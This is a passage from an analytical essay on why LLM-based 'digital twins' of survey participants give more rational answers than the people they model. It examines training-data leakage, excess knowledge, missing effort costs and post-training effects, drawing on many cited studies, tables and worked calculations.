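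Peng and colleagues think leakage is the probable cause. The organ donation experiment is a standard example in writing about behavioural science, so a model's training data will include many statements that people stick with the default. If so, the twins reproduced the published finding, although the 600 people they modelled didn't show the effect. The news-sharing sub-study fits this explanation too. Twins there preferred trustworthy sources and articles with many likes, as earlier research would predict, while the people had no significant preference between trustworthy and untrustworthy sources.

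But the contrast between a known design and a new one is less clear-cut than it sounds. Peng and colleagues call the green energy task novel in their main text, but according to their supplement it was also a published scenario, with only the company names changed. The gap between the two twin coefficients (0.92 − 0.14 = 0.78, with a standard error of about 0.14) is too large to be chance. But the two tasks differ in subject as well as in how well known they are, and a model's answers might lean more strongly one way on organ donation than on electricity. A better test would keep the subject and change only the wording.

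Leakage also doesn't always push a model towards the human error. All 16 experiments in the Twin-2K-500 battery came from published work, and the twins still failed to reproduce many of the effects. An article about probability matching usually explains that people match and that they would do better to maximise. A model trained on such an article has both answers in its training data and could give either. Leakage can therefore explain why a particular bias appears, but we can't use it to predict which biases will.

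Only the products in the decoy experiment were new. The attraction effect is standard material in marketing textbooks, so if the model had learned the general lesson that decoys work, it could have applied that lesson to printers. Any leakage therefore seems to have depended on recognising the specific experiment.

### Steering a recommendation algorithm

Netflix and TikTok recommend videos based partly on what a user has watched and rated, so a user can influence future recommendations by rating a video or scrolling past it quickly. Peng and colleagues treat this behavior as another sign of hyper-rationality, and twins reported it much more than people did.

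| | People | Twins |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok: rates videos to steer recommendations | 53.0% | 78.2% |
| Netflix: rates videos to steer recommendations | 54.3% | 99.5% |
| TikTok: changes behaviour after unwanted content | 50.9% | 95.7% |
| Netflix: changes behaviour after unwanted content | 31.1% | 93.9% |

These gaps are large, but they come from self-reports, and the twins' self-reports are inconsistent. Of the 234 TikTok twins, 51.3% reported never using TikTok, yet 95.7% described how they typically steer it. At least 47% must therefore have given both answers, which a rational user would not do, because someone who never opens the app has nothing to steer.

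The format may explain part of the gap. All of these questions asked participants to tick every answer that applied, and twins tended to tick more boxes. Asked what control they wanted over TikTok's recommendations, twins selected 4.88 kinds on average, compared with 1.99 for people. They were also more likely to report watching or liking things on TikTok just to be polite (25% against 11%), which is not a strategic motive. People filling in a survey often stop after ticking one or two boxes. A model that considers every option would appear more strategic and more polite even if it reasoned no better than people.

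### Preferences and beliefs

Outside the twin studies, there is evidence that models answer more like people on some tasks as they improve. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta 16 classic questions, 100 times each and without personas. Six questions were about preferences, such as how much risk to accept, and ten were about beliefs, such as how to judge a probability. The researchers classed each response as rational, human-like (wrong in the way most people are wrong) or neither.

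One preference question has two versions. In the first, you have been given $1,000 and must choose between another $500 for certain and a coin flip for another $1,000 or nothing. In the second, you have been given $2,000 and must choose between losing $500 for certain and a coin flip between losing $1,000 and losing nothing. In both versions, the safe choice leaves you with $1,500 and the gamble with either $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the safe choice in the first and the gamble in the second. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same on all 100 attempts, while Llama 3 70B gave the rational answer on all 100.

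In general, larger and newer models were more human-like on preferences and more rational on beliefs. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one of six preference questions, and Claude 3 Opus to four. Gemini 1.0 Pro gave mostly rational answers to two of ten belief questions, and Gemini 1.5 Pro to all ten. Bini and colleagues conjecture that training on human feedback makes a model's preferences more human, while more data and computing power help it find the statistically correct answer.

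Its rationality about beliefs had limits, though. In a forecasting task, the models saw a series of numbers generated by

xₜ = μ + ρxₜ₋₁ + εₜ

where μ is a constant, ε is random noise, and ρ is the share of each value that carries over to the next. People tend to forecast as if ρ were higher than it is, expecting a high number to stay high for too long. The large models' forecasts one step ahead were about right. Five steps ahead, they made the human mistake.

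This division between preferences and beliefs doesn't fit the twin results well. Framing concerns preferences, yet five of the seven models didn't show the framing effect when given a persona. The Linda problem concerns beliefs, yet all seven got it wrong, whereas GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B never did in the tests by Bini and colleagues. The difference on the Linda problem is probably due to the study design. Each twin saw just one description of Linda, while Bini and colleagues could only class a single response as rational if the model had compared both. Seeing both versions doesn't always help, since the models saw both versions of the $1,000 question together and still chose inconsistently, although the prompt told them to treat the two as separate.

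The models also date from 2022 to 2024, so the trend may not have continued. None of them was answering as a particular person. The closest they came to a persona was an instruction to think like an ordinary retail investor. This lowered the rate of rational answers by 3.9 percentage points on questions about preferences and had no significant effect on questions about beliefs.

### Biases that grow or reverse

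Reversed and exaggerated biases also appear in other simulations. Stamatogiannakis, Ghodsinia and colleagues ran ten experiments on well-known biases in *How human is the machine?* (2025), and found that models reduced some, amplified some and reversed others. The answers also varied between models, and within one model over time. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), Sun, Li and colleagues asked models how sure they were of their answers to reasoning problems with known solutions. The models were overconfident, whereas a perfectly rational respondent would know how often it was wrong.

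The prompt can also create a bias. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 reproduced people's framing effects and preference for the status quo under fairly neutral instructions. When explicitly told to simulate human bias, it exaggerated these effects and produced others that people had not shown.

Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) make the broadest comparison in *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*. They rebuilt 12 published experiments, chosen because later studies supported the findings, and ran them on ten models with four kinds of prompt, from no persona to a detailed backstory. One score estimates how often the simulated participants lead to the same conclusion as the human ones about whether an effect exists and in which direction. It ranged from 0.36 to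 0.59. Another score compares the size of the effects, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for unrelated effects. It never rose above 0.29. A better persona often improved one result and worsened another.

These simulated participants were not twins of real people, so their scores can't be applied directly to twins. But the results are evidence against the idea that a model simply reproduces human behaviour without the mistakes. Any explanation of the normative gap has to account for the near-unanimous correct answers on tasks like probability matching, and also for the Linda effect in every model, the reversed sunk cost effect, and the default effect that appeared in the twins but not in the people they modelled.

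The table sets out the main results. "Models" refers to GPT-4.1 mini and the six that Zhang and Ma tested.

| Task | People | Twins | Already published? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability matching | About 30% maximised | All maximised, in 7 of 7 models | Yes |
| Risky vaccine | About 45% refused | 0.2% to 9.4% refused in 6 models; V4-Flash showed the human bias | Yes |
| Sunk cost | Bought more after spending | Reversed in 6 of 7 models | Yes, with small updates |
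| Framing | Bias present | Present in 2 of 7 models | Yes |
| Myside bias | Bias present | Present in 2 of 7 models | Yes |
| Denominator neglect | Bias present | Present in 2 of 7 models | Yes |
| Allais problem | Bias present | Present in 3 of 7 models | Yes |
| Outcome bias | Bias present | Present in 4 of 7 models | Yes |
| Less is more | Bias present | Present in 4 of 7 models | Yes |
| Relative savings | Bias present | Present in 6 of 7 models | Yes |
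| Buying and selling prices | Bias present | Present in 6 of 7 models | Yes |
| Linda problem | Bias present | Present in 7 of 7 models | Yes |
| False consensus | Bias present | Present in 7 of 7 models | Yes |
| Attraction effect | Present | Not significant | Effect yes, products new |
| Compromise effect | Not significant | Reversed | Effect yes, products new |
| Organ donation default | Not significant | Strong | Yes, same wording |
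| Green energy default | Strong | Not significant | Yes, company names changed |
| Rating videos to steer Netflix | 54.3% | 99.5% | Survey based on a published idea |

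## First explanation: the model knows too much and lacks the causes of human error

Peng and colleagues suggest that twins may have a version of what psychologists call the curse of knowledge, the difficulty experts have in guessing what beginners know. A prompt can add facts about a person, but it cannot delete anything the model learned in training. The twin of someone who has never rented a car still runs on a model trained on a lot of text about car rental.

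The second half of the explanation is that people get things wrong partly because thinking takes effort, a bad guess is embarrassing and attention runs out. A model has none of these problems, so it has no reason of its own to pick the lazy or cautious option. If both halves are right, a twin should give near-perfect answers however detailed its profile is.

### Fees and African countries

The best evidence for the first half of this explanation, that the model knows too much, comes from a sub-study on the fees that businesses add to their advertised prices, such as resort fees at hotels and concession recovery fees at car rental firms. Peng and colleagues showed 400 people six fees each, from a list of 19, and asked them to choose the right definition of each fee from four options. People got 51.75% right, while their twins got 99.88% right. This gap of 48 points is larger than the one for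 guesstimation. The average and spread of the twins' scores imply that they made three mistakes in 2,400 answers, and that two twins made all three.

Even the human score flatters the humans, because a person who knows nothing still gets a quarter of the questions right by guessing. If people guessed at random whenever they didn't know, the share of definitions they did know, k, satisfies

k + (1 − k)/4 = 0.5175

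which gives k = 0.36. So the twins needed to be ignorant of about two-thirds of the fees, and they were ignorant of almost none.

The study may have given the twins the correct answers. After each answer, the survey told people whether they were right and showed them the correct definition. The researchers turned each survey into text for the twins but don't state whether that text included the definitions. If it did, the model could have copied the answers from later in the prompt. GPT-4.1 would probably know most of these fees anyway, so I would expect a large gap to remain without the definitions.

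Knowledge can also remove a bias without improving reasoning. Anchoring only works on people who are unsure of the answer. In Zhang and Ma's tests, the twins often gave the true number of African countries, 54. They did so in 99.95% of cases with Qwen 2.5 Max, 99.32% with Gemma-4-31B and 92.95% with gpt-oss-120b. Because these twins already knew the figure, their answers are no evidence that they handle uncertainty better than people.

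Aher, Arriaga and Kalai described this problem as early as 2023, in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans and Replicate Human Subject Studies*. One of the experiments they simulated tested the wisdom of crowds, in which many people estimate a quantity they don't know and their errors partly cancel out. Some models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, gave individual answers that were far too accurate for a realistic crowd. Aher and colleagues named this the hyper-accuracy distortion.

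### Asking a model to know less

The obvious remedy is to tell the model what the person doesn't know. Models are good at professing such ignorance. In a sub-study on luxury clothing, for example, twins rated themselves as less familiar with digital product passports than people did (2.08 against 2.68). It is less clear whether this professed ignorance affects their other answers.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* by telling models to play someone who had never heard of an obscure but real item, such as psyllium husk. They asked two of the models directly whether they knew the item, and each answered no all 96 times. In a separate experiment, five models rated real items and invented ones with similar names, such as "psyllyer humb", on a scale from 1 to 7. Real items with good reputations scored 0.32 points higher than the invented ones, even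 though the persona had supposedly heard of neither.

This leak is real but small, about 5% of the scale's range. Lee and colleagues also didn't compare the model with people, who might prefer a real word to a made-up one too. Their result is better evidence that a model's denials are unreliable than that its knowledge overrides its role.

*The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) reports a much larger leak. In one of Zhang's scenes, two mechanics mention that the warehouse is the hiding place of a mirror, but they are speaking Spanish, which the character listening to them doesn't understand. A companion then asks the character what the mechanics said. Each scene had a second version with a different secret, so that Zhang could subtract lucky guesses. After this correction, 11 open-weight models (ones that anyone can download) gave away the secret 67% of the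 time when the character couldn't understand the speech, and 72% of the time when the character couldn't hear it. Most of these models could correctly state what the character was able to perceive, but didn't apply this knowledge when speaking in role.

However, five of the six proprietary models that Zhang tested rarely leaked. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 stayed at or below 1%. So some models can act as if they lacked knowledge, though not always reliably. Gemini 3.1 Pro's leak rate on inaudible speech rose from 0% to 21% when Zhang changed the layout and wording of the prompt but not the facts.

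A model has a harder task as a twin than as one of Zhang's characters, because the prompt for a character marks exactly which sentence the character missed. A twin's profile includes numeracy and logic scores but doesn't list what the person has never heard of. To play someone who doesn't know what a concession recovery fee is, the model would have to infer from the profile that the person probably doesn't know, and then choose a plausible wrong definition. A model's success at hiding information that the prompt clearly marks doesn't show that it can do this.

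*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) found that telling a model to act as if its knowledge ended at an earlier date works only in part. According to *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026), base models also struggle to "unknow" things. They reproduce many typical human errors, but usually less often than people make them. Because base models have had no training as assistants, post-training cannot account for all of the excess knowledge.

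### Playing a weak student

Schools offer a cleaner test because they have good records of pupils' mistakes. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, used reading tests taken by 2,359 Norwegian children aged about 8 to 11. The children in the comparison group got 68.7% of the questions right. Six models instructed to answer as a typical fifth-grader got between 95.6% and 98.5%, although they were also told that the student may not always answer correctly.

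Outside knowledge can't be the main reason here, because the answers were in the text and the children could read it too. The models were better at using the same information. This result is more relevant to guesstimation and synthesis than the fee study is, because those tasks also supplied the data.

Balog and Bakken then limited how much of the text the models could use. Each model read the text and wrote down at most four facts from it. The program then deleted the text, and the model answered from its notes alone. The table shows how this changed the gap between the average scores of models and children. It also shows the correlation across questions, which measures whether the same questions were hard for both.

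| | Score gap, ordinary prompt | Score gap, four facts | Difficulty correlation, ordinary prompt | Difficulty correlation, four facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27.9 points | 3.7 points | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 28.5 points | 3.1 points | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.7 points | 12.9 points | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 29.8 points | 9.1 points | 0.25 | 0.24 |

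Taking information away worked far better than asking the model to pretend, but the models still got different questions wrong than the children did. Between two groups of real pupils, question difficulty correlated at 0.90. A model with four facts fails when the answer isn't among them, while a child may fail because a word is unfamiliar or because they are hungry. Balog and Bakken acknowledge that they did not model anxiety, fatigue or motivation. A model without the causes of human error can match the number of errors people make, but apparently not which questions they get wrong.

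Models also tend to abandon the errors they are asked to simulate. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) had models play students with a particular misconception, such as a faulty method for solving a type of problem. Real students often hold on to such misconceptions, but the models dropped them after any corrective signal and worked out the answer afresh.

### Mistakes that come from costs

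Suppose that a person will make a rough estimate if its value to them, b, is greater than the effort it takes, c, plus the embarrassment they expect if it turns out badly, e:

b > c + e

People differ in how much they mind effort and embarrassment. If the inequality holds for 59.4% of them, 59.4% will estimate. With c and e set to zero, everyone who sees any value in estimating will do it, so the rate rises to nearly 100% even with no difference in knowledge or intelligence.

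There is some evidence that effort affects twins less than it affects people. In the luxury clothing sub-study, Peng and colleagues compared the length of texts that people and their twins wrote. The average logarithm of the word count was 3.50 for people and 4.42 for twins. If these are natural logarithms, a typical person wrote about 33 words and a typical twin about 83. A person who has to type has a reason to stop early. The role of embarrassment is more of a conjecture, because neither this sub-study nor the one on guesstimation measured it.

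A model also has no aversion to thinking for longer. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that models which write out their reasoning before answering make choices closer to expected utility theory than models which don't. Without explicit instructions, they defaulted to maximising expected gains.

But a language model can predict the effects of tiredness without getting tired. Its training data contain many descriptions of people who gave up on a form halfway through or kept quiet in a meeting for fear of looking stupid. *Sparks of Rationality* found that researchers can shift a model's choices in human directions by introducing emotions, either through the prompt or by altering the model's internal activity. So the absence of tiredness or fear of embarrassment isn't enough to explain the twins' answers. We also need to explain why the model doesn't use what it learned about these feelings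 in training.

### A rational baseline plus a correction

Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, tries to fill this gap with a theory of how people and models play strategic games. Behavioural economists often describe a human choice as the rational choice plus a correction. Teo proposes that models produce only the first part:

human choice = rational baseline + δ

model's choice = rational baseline

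In the ultimatum game, for instance, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. A responder who cares only about money should accept any positive amount, but in experiments people often reject offers below about 30% of the total. δ is the difference between how that responder would behave and how people do.

Teo attributes δ to limits on human thinking, such as working memory, time pressure and attention. People have to work out what to do within these limits. A model can skip this work because textbooks and papers contain the solutions to all the famous games, which it can retrieve and recombine. A prompt can still get a model to act fair-minded or afraid of losses, but Teo argues that the model is then retrieving examples of human behaviour and is not subject to the limits that cause it.

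The equations alone say little, since δ is by definition whatever separates people from the baseline. The theory becomes testable through its predictions:

- On famous games, models should stay close to the rational solution unless the prompt invites them to behave otherwise.
- On new games with no published solution, models should make errors, but of a different kind from people's.
- People should deviate more when they face a named opponent than when they see only the average behaviour of a group. Teo predicts a difference of at least half a standard deviation.
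- In repeated games, a person's choice should depend on their previous one, while a model's should not.
- Human deviations should survive a rewording of the question, while a model's imitation of them should vary with the wording.

A well-known guessing game fits the theory. Players each choose a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average. If everyone else chooses at random, the average will be 50 and the best choice is about 33. If everyone else realises this and chooses 33, the best choice is about 22. Repeating this reasoning leads to zero, the solution for perfectly rational players who know that the others are perfectly rational too. People guess about 37 on average. Capable models guess about 18, according to earlier work that Teo describes in a second paper.

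Other games don't fit at all. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, so the rational rate of cooperation is zero. In one study that Teo cites, people cooperated 37% of the time and GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time, which is further from the rational rate. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) reports that in both games it covers, the prisoner's dilemma and rock-paper-scissors, models departed from the game-theoretic solution in the same directions as people, but further.

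*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), Teo's second paper, also conflicts with part of the theory. Teo had Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes play a game in which four players each get 20 tokens per round and can put some into a shared pot. Each token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to every player, or 1.6 in total, so contributing benefits the group but a selfish player contributes nothing. People start by contributing about half and give less and less over ten rounds, which moves them towards that rational baseline. The models' contributions stayed flat or rose at every size. This supports the prediction that models don't adjust from round to round as people do, but it contradicts the claim that they play the rational baseline.

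A forecasting task in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) shows that models can seem more rational than people when they are only less responsive. Participants forecast demand for a product, and the researchers measured how much of each surprise they carried into the next forecast. In a stable market the ideal is 0, because every surprise is noise, and people scored 0.59. In an unstable market the ideal is 0.94, and people scored 0.89. All the models reacted less than people in both markets, which put them closer to the ideal in the stable market and further from it in the unstable one. A researcher who had tested only the stable market might have concluded that the models were hyper-rational.

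I think the first equation is useful and the second is wrong. Models make plenty of systematic errors, such as the reversed sunk cost effect, which appeared in six of the seven models tested as twins. A narrower idea still holds, which is that a model's errors have different causes from a person's, so the two sets of errors coincide on some tasks and not on others.

### Whether models expect people to be rational

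Apart from its knowledge and its lack of human limits, the model may also give normative answers because it represents people as more rational than they are. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) compared models with a large data set of human choices between gambles. Both when simulating people and when predicting them, models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus gave choices closer to expected value than the real ones. People tend to make the same mistake about one another, so a model could have learned it from what people write.

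In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a later test with exam questions instead of gambles. They gave 21 models and model variants the questions and correct answers, and asked how hard students would find the questions. The stronger models rated them as easier than students found them. The correlation between predicted and actual difficulty averaged only 0.28. GPT-5 scored 0.34, below GPT-4.1's 0.44, so a more capable model wasn't necessarily a better judge.

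The models predicted poorly which questions students would find difficult, but when Li and colleagues ranked the questions by how many models got them wrong, that ranking matched human difficulty even less well. Zhang's role-playing models described a character's limits correctly but then did not stay within them. Both results suggest that a model describes human limitations more accurately than it reproduces them when it answers in someone's place.

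To separate the two possibilities for guesstimation, researchers could show GPT-4.1 the question and ask what percentage of American adults would choose to estimate, rather than asking it to answer as each person. An answer of 95% would mean that GPT-4.1 is wrong about how people behave, while 60% would mean that it is right about people overall and the error arises when it answers as individuals.

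### How much of the guesstimation gap this explains

Choosing to estimate doesn't require a fact that 40% of adults lack, as defining a resort fee does. The researchers supplied the information, and people had to decide whether to use it. At most, someone might have declined because the estimate also needed an outside figure they didn't have. Factual knowledge therefore explains the resort fee and African countries results well, but hardly explains the guesstimation result.

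Familiarity with business advice might be a better explanation, since it would let the model recognise the recommended option, but it doesn't explain why the twins also gave that answer on behalf of people who didn't choose it. A good actor who knows the right answer can still play a character who gets it wrong, so something else must have made the model give the answer it recognised. Either an over-rational picture of people or a trained habit of answering correctly would be enough to cause this.

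Effort and the fear of looking foolish explain the synthesis result more easily than the guesstimation result. Writing a synthesis takes more work than writing a summary, but guesstimation was a closed question, where ticking one box takes no more effort than ticking another, unless people also had to do the sum. The fear of looking foolish should be weak in an online survey that no colleague or boss will see. If these were the main causes, one would expect synthesis to have the larger gap, but guesstimation did, at 40.5 points against 28.3.

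Researchers could test this on people alone by offering half the participants a bonus for a close estimate and no penalty for a bad one. If nearly all of that group chose to estimate, the 40.6% who originally declined were probably avoiding a downside that the twins never faced. If the rate stayed near 59%, most of those who declined didn't think guessing was the right thing to do.

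## Second explanation: assistants are trained to give correct answers

A base model learns to predict text that people wrote, including their mistakes. If most people who discuss a puzzle online get it wrong, a wrong answer is the most likely continuation, so the model learns to give it. On this explanation, the model learns human errors in pretraining, and post-training then replaces them by rewarding approved answers. The replacement would have to hold even when the model is told to answer as somebody else, since every twin's prompt contains that instruction.

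OpenAI has not released GPT-4.1's base model, so outsiders can't compare the twins with versions that never went through post-training. The evidence comes from open-weight models, whose developers often publish versions from before and after post-training.

### Predicting people before and after post-training

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested such models on Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments, with 208,021 participants and 25,906,599 responses. Each transcript contains one person's whole session as plain text, including the instructions, every item and every response. In one transcript, the participant judges whether compounds such as "bloodshed" and "bunkpunk" are real English words. The participant wrongly rejects "seaplane", a mistake to which a good model of people should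 assign some probability.

The researchers ran each model on transcripts they had set aside for testing, and recorded the probability it gave to what the person did next. From this they calculated the negative log-likelihood,

loss = −ln(probability of the person's actual response)

and averaged it over responses, so a lower figure means a better fit. Suppose three models had to predict who would guesstimate in the study by Peng and colleagues, and each gave the same probability for everyone.

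| Probability given to guesstimating | Loss for a person who did | Loss for a person who didn't | Average over the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59.4% | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 6.91 | 2.81 |

The third model's favoured answer is right for 59.4% of people, but the model's loss is four times that of a coin toss. This is because it assigned a probability of one in a thousand to the answer the other 40.6% gave, and the loss heavily penalises confident mistakes.

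In almost every direct comparison, the post-trained model predicted people less well than its base model. Binz and colleagues report the size of the difference as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, increased the loss by an average of d = 0.11, training to reason step by step by 0.14, and training to handle images by 0.07. Training on images does little to teach a model to solve puzzles correctly, so some of the increase may come from further training of any kind.

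These effects are small, since even d = 0.2 is conventionally considered small. If the losses followed bell curves, d = 0.11 would mean that a random loss from the post-trained model exceeds one from the base model about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. The average could hide large effects on a few tasks, but it is not evidence that post-training usually produces gaps of 40 points.

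Loss on Psych-201 also measures more than the normative gap. The dataset includes experiments on memory, word recognition and the perception of brightness. A higher loss means that a model predicted people less well, possibly because its answers were too correct, too confident or wrong in unusual ways.

Among the types of task, post-training did the most harm in reasoning and the psychology of language. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models may pick up the shortcuts people use when they reason, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them. They did not test this interpretation separately, and it covers only the reasoning tasks. For language tasks, they suggest instead that a base model is a model of human language and further training pulls it away from that.

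The difference between base and instruction-tuned models has grown from one generation of Alibaba's Qwen to the next.

| Generation | Average loss from instruction tuning (d) |
|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.16 |

The base models became better at predicting people over the same period, so the widening gap doesn't necessarily mean the assistants became worse. Not every developer's models follow this pattern. DeepSeek V4-Flash, for example, reproduced more human biases as a twin than its predecessors did.

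### Where post-training helps

Post-training can also improve predictions. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 pairs of open-weight models, each a base model and its tuned version. For each pair, they checked which model's probabilities correlated better with people's choices.

| Type of decision | Base model better | Tuned model better |
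|---|---|---|
| Games over several rounds | 213 | 22 |
| One-shot games | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between two lotteries | 28 | 62 |

In the longer games, people split a sum of money, haggled over a price, decided whether to believe a seller, or played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma or another simple game. Their choices depended on what had already happened. For instance, someone might turn down a decent offer because the previous one was insulting. Base models captured this behaviour better than tuned models, but only once there was a history to respond to. In the first round of bargaining, tuned models won 61 comparisons to the base models' 32. From the second round on, base models won 82 to 4.

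This may explain why Binz and colleagues found a disadvantage in every area, including risky choice. Their transcripts include everything the participant did earlier in the session, so the model also has a history to draw on for most responses. The two measures also differ, since negative log-likelihood penalises overconfidence in a way that correlation doesn't.

Shapira and colleagues also tried prompts that told the models to play a naive, selfish or emotional person. The base models still won at least 94% of the comparisons in bargaining and negotiation. Asking a tuned model to be more human was not enough to undo the effect of tuning, and the twins' prompt relies on that kind of request.

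The most direct evidence of a shift towards normative answers comes from the one-shot games. The usual standard of rational play is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. The tuned models' predictions had an average correlation of 0.41 with the equilibrium, compared with 0.28 for the base models. People's actual choices had a correlation of 0.62, so the tuned models were not hyper-rational in these games. Tuning moved them towards both the normative answer and people's behaviour.

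Guesstimation is a single question with no opponent and no earlier rounds, so it resembles the decisions on which tuned models did better. This fits poorly with a simple version of the explanation, in which post-training always makes a model less like people. Shapira and colleagues argue that tuning helps when people mostly do what the standard recommends and hurts when they don't. Only 59.4% of people followed the recommendation to guesstimate, so it isn't obvious which case applies.

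### Training to reason

Training a model to write out its reasoning has a clearer effect on choices about money. *Sparks of Rationality* tested models on four basic axioms of rational choice. One of them, transitivity, requires someone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. Models satisfied the axioms more often when they wrote out their reasoning first.

The researchers then studied one small model, Qwen3-4B, in more detail. With its reasoning switched on, it nearly always chose the option with the higher expected value. For example, a person offered either $5 for certain or a 10% chance of $100 may well take the $5, but a model that compares expected values takes the gamble, which is worth $10 on average. Qwen3-4B also took stated probabilities close to face value, whereas people tend to give small probabilities too much weight. It showed little sign of loss aversion, the human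 tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain.

It was not rational in every respect. When two bets had the same expected value, it strongly preferred known odds to unknown odds. This exception is relevant to guesstimation, where information is missing. A model that maximises expected value when it has all the numbers may not act as readily without them.

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models and 360 people the same choices between gambles and compared their answers with those of an imaginary player who always takes the higher expected payoff. The correlation with this player's choices was 0.86 to 1 for the leading reasoning models and below 0.5 for the leading conversational models. It was only 0.14 for people, probably because the researchers had picked gambles on which people tend not to take the higher expected payoff.

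Ge and colleagues found that the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model, behaved like a conversational model, while the version trained for mathematics behaved like a reasoning model. They found the same difference in other model families and concluded that training in mathematical reasoning explains most of it. This fits the idea that rewarding correct answers makes a model more rational, even on questions outside mathematics.

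However, it doesn't explain the guesstimation result, because GPT-4.1 was one of the conversational models. Models in that group changed their choices when the researchers reversed the order of the options, and they were more sensitive than people to whether a gamble involved gains or losses. The twins' survey template also had space only for answers, with no room for working them out first. If post-training caused the twins' 99.9%, it must have been the ordinary post-training that makes a model a helpful assistant. Training in mathematics is more likely to widen the gap in twins built on newer reasoning models, at least for choices between gambles.

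### A new favourite, or more certainty about the old one

Post-training could produce a normative gap in two ways. It could change which answer the model assigns the highest probability, or it could keep the same top answer and make the model give it nearly every time. Only the first requires the model to mispredict what most people do.

The twins' temperature of 0.7 can't make a model nearly certain by itself, since it would raise a true probability of 59.4% to only about 63%. A temperature of T raises the odds to the power 1/T, and the odds here start at 1.46 to 1, so reaching 99.9% would take

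T = ln(1.46) / ln(999) ≈ 0.055

At a temperature of zero, the model would give the most common answer for everyone, so the share would be 100% even though the model had made no error about the majority.

The researchers did not use so low a temperature for the main results, so any concentration must already have been present in the model's probabilities. Post-training can put it there. Shapira and colleagues describe the standard mathematical account of training on rewards, in which a penalty keeps the model close to where it started. The ideal result of such training is

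new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and a smaller β means a weaker penalty. With two options, training therefore multiplies the odds by exp(difference in reward / β). To produce 99.9% at a temperature of 0.7, the model needs a probability of about 99.2% before the temperature takes effect, which is odds of 126 to 1. Starting from 1.46 to 1, the multiplier must be about 86, so raters would have to prefer guesstimating by about 4.5 times β.

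The same multiplier would also turn a minority answer into the majority one. If the base model had given guesstimating a probability of only 40%, the multiplier would raise it to 98.3%. Lowering the temperature can't do this, because it always favours whichever answer was already more likely.

In several of the tasks with large gaps, the normative answer was also the majority answer. Among people, 59.4% guesstimated, 71.5% synthesised and about 55% accepted the vaccine. Even a model with accurate estimates of how people answer would look highly rational on all three tasks if it always gave each person's most likely answer and the profiles revealed little about who was in the minority. If the profiles revealed more, the non-normative answer would be the most likely one for some people, and their twins would give it.

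Probability matching could be a less obvious case of the same thing, depending on the format. If participants predict the die rolls one at a time, a model that gives the most likely prediction for each roll will maximise even if it doesn't understand why maximising is better. If they instead choose one strategy from a list, a model that gives the most likely answer will maximise only if maximising is the most popular choice.

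The best test is a question on which most people do not give the normative answer. The questions about Netflix include one example, in which only 31.1% of people but 93.9% of twins reported changing their behaviour to steer the algorithm after seeing unwanted content. If the twins had simply given the most common human answer, their figure would have been close to zero, so the model's most likely answer must have shifted away from the one most people give. The twins' general tendency to tick more boxes may also have contributed to their higher figure.

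Binz and colleagues provide broader evidence that greater certainty is not the only cause. For the experiments with a fixed set of options, they also measured accuracy, meaning how often a model's predictions matched what people chose. A model that gives guesstimating a probability of 59.4% and one that gives it 99.9% both predict guesstimating, and both are right for the 59.4% of people who chose it. If post-training had only made models more certain, accuracy should have stayed the same or risen. It fell, so post-training must have changed which answer the models rated most likely in some cases. But this doesn't show that the new answers were the normative ones, and all the models they tested were open-weight.

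### Questions on which people disagree

Greater certainty should do the most damage where people are divided. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, tested this with a benchmark that combines 20 data sets on subjects such as moral dilemmas, risky choices and political attitudes. They asked 45 models to predict what share of a group would choose each option, and scored the predictions as follows:

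score = 100 × (1 − distance from people to model / distance from people to an even split)

A perfect prediction scores 100, and dividing the group evenly among the options scores 0. With two options, the distance is just the difference between the two shares for one of them. On guesstimation, the twins were 40.5 points away from the people and an even split would have been 9.4 points away, so the twins would score

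100 × (1 − 40.5 / 9.4) = −331

On synthesis they would score −32. Tossing a coin for each person would have represented the panel more accurately on both questions. The benchmark averages the distance in the formula's denominator over a whole data set, which makes scores for single questions less extreme.

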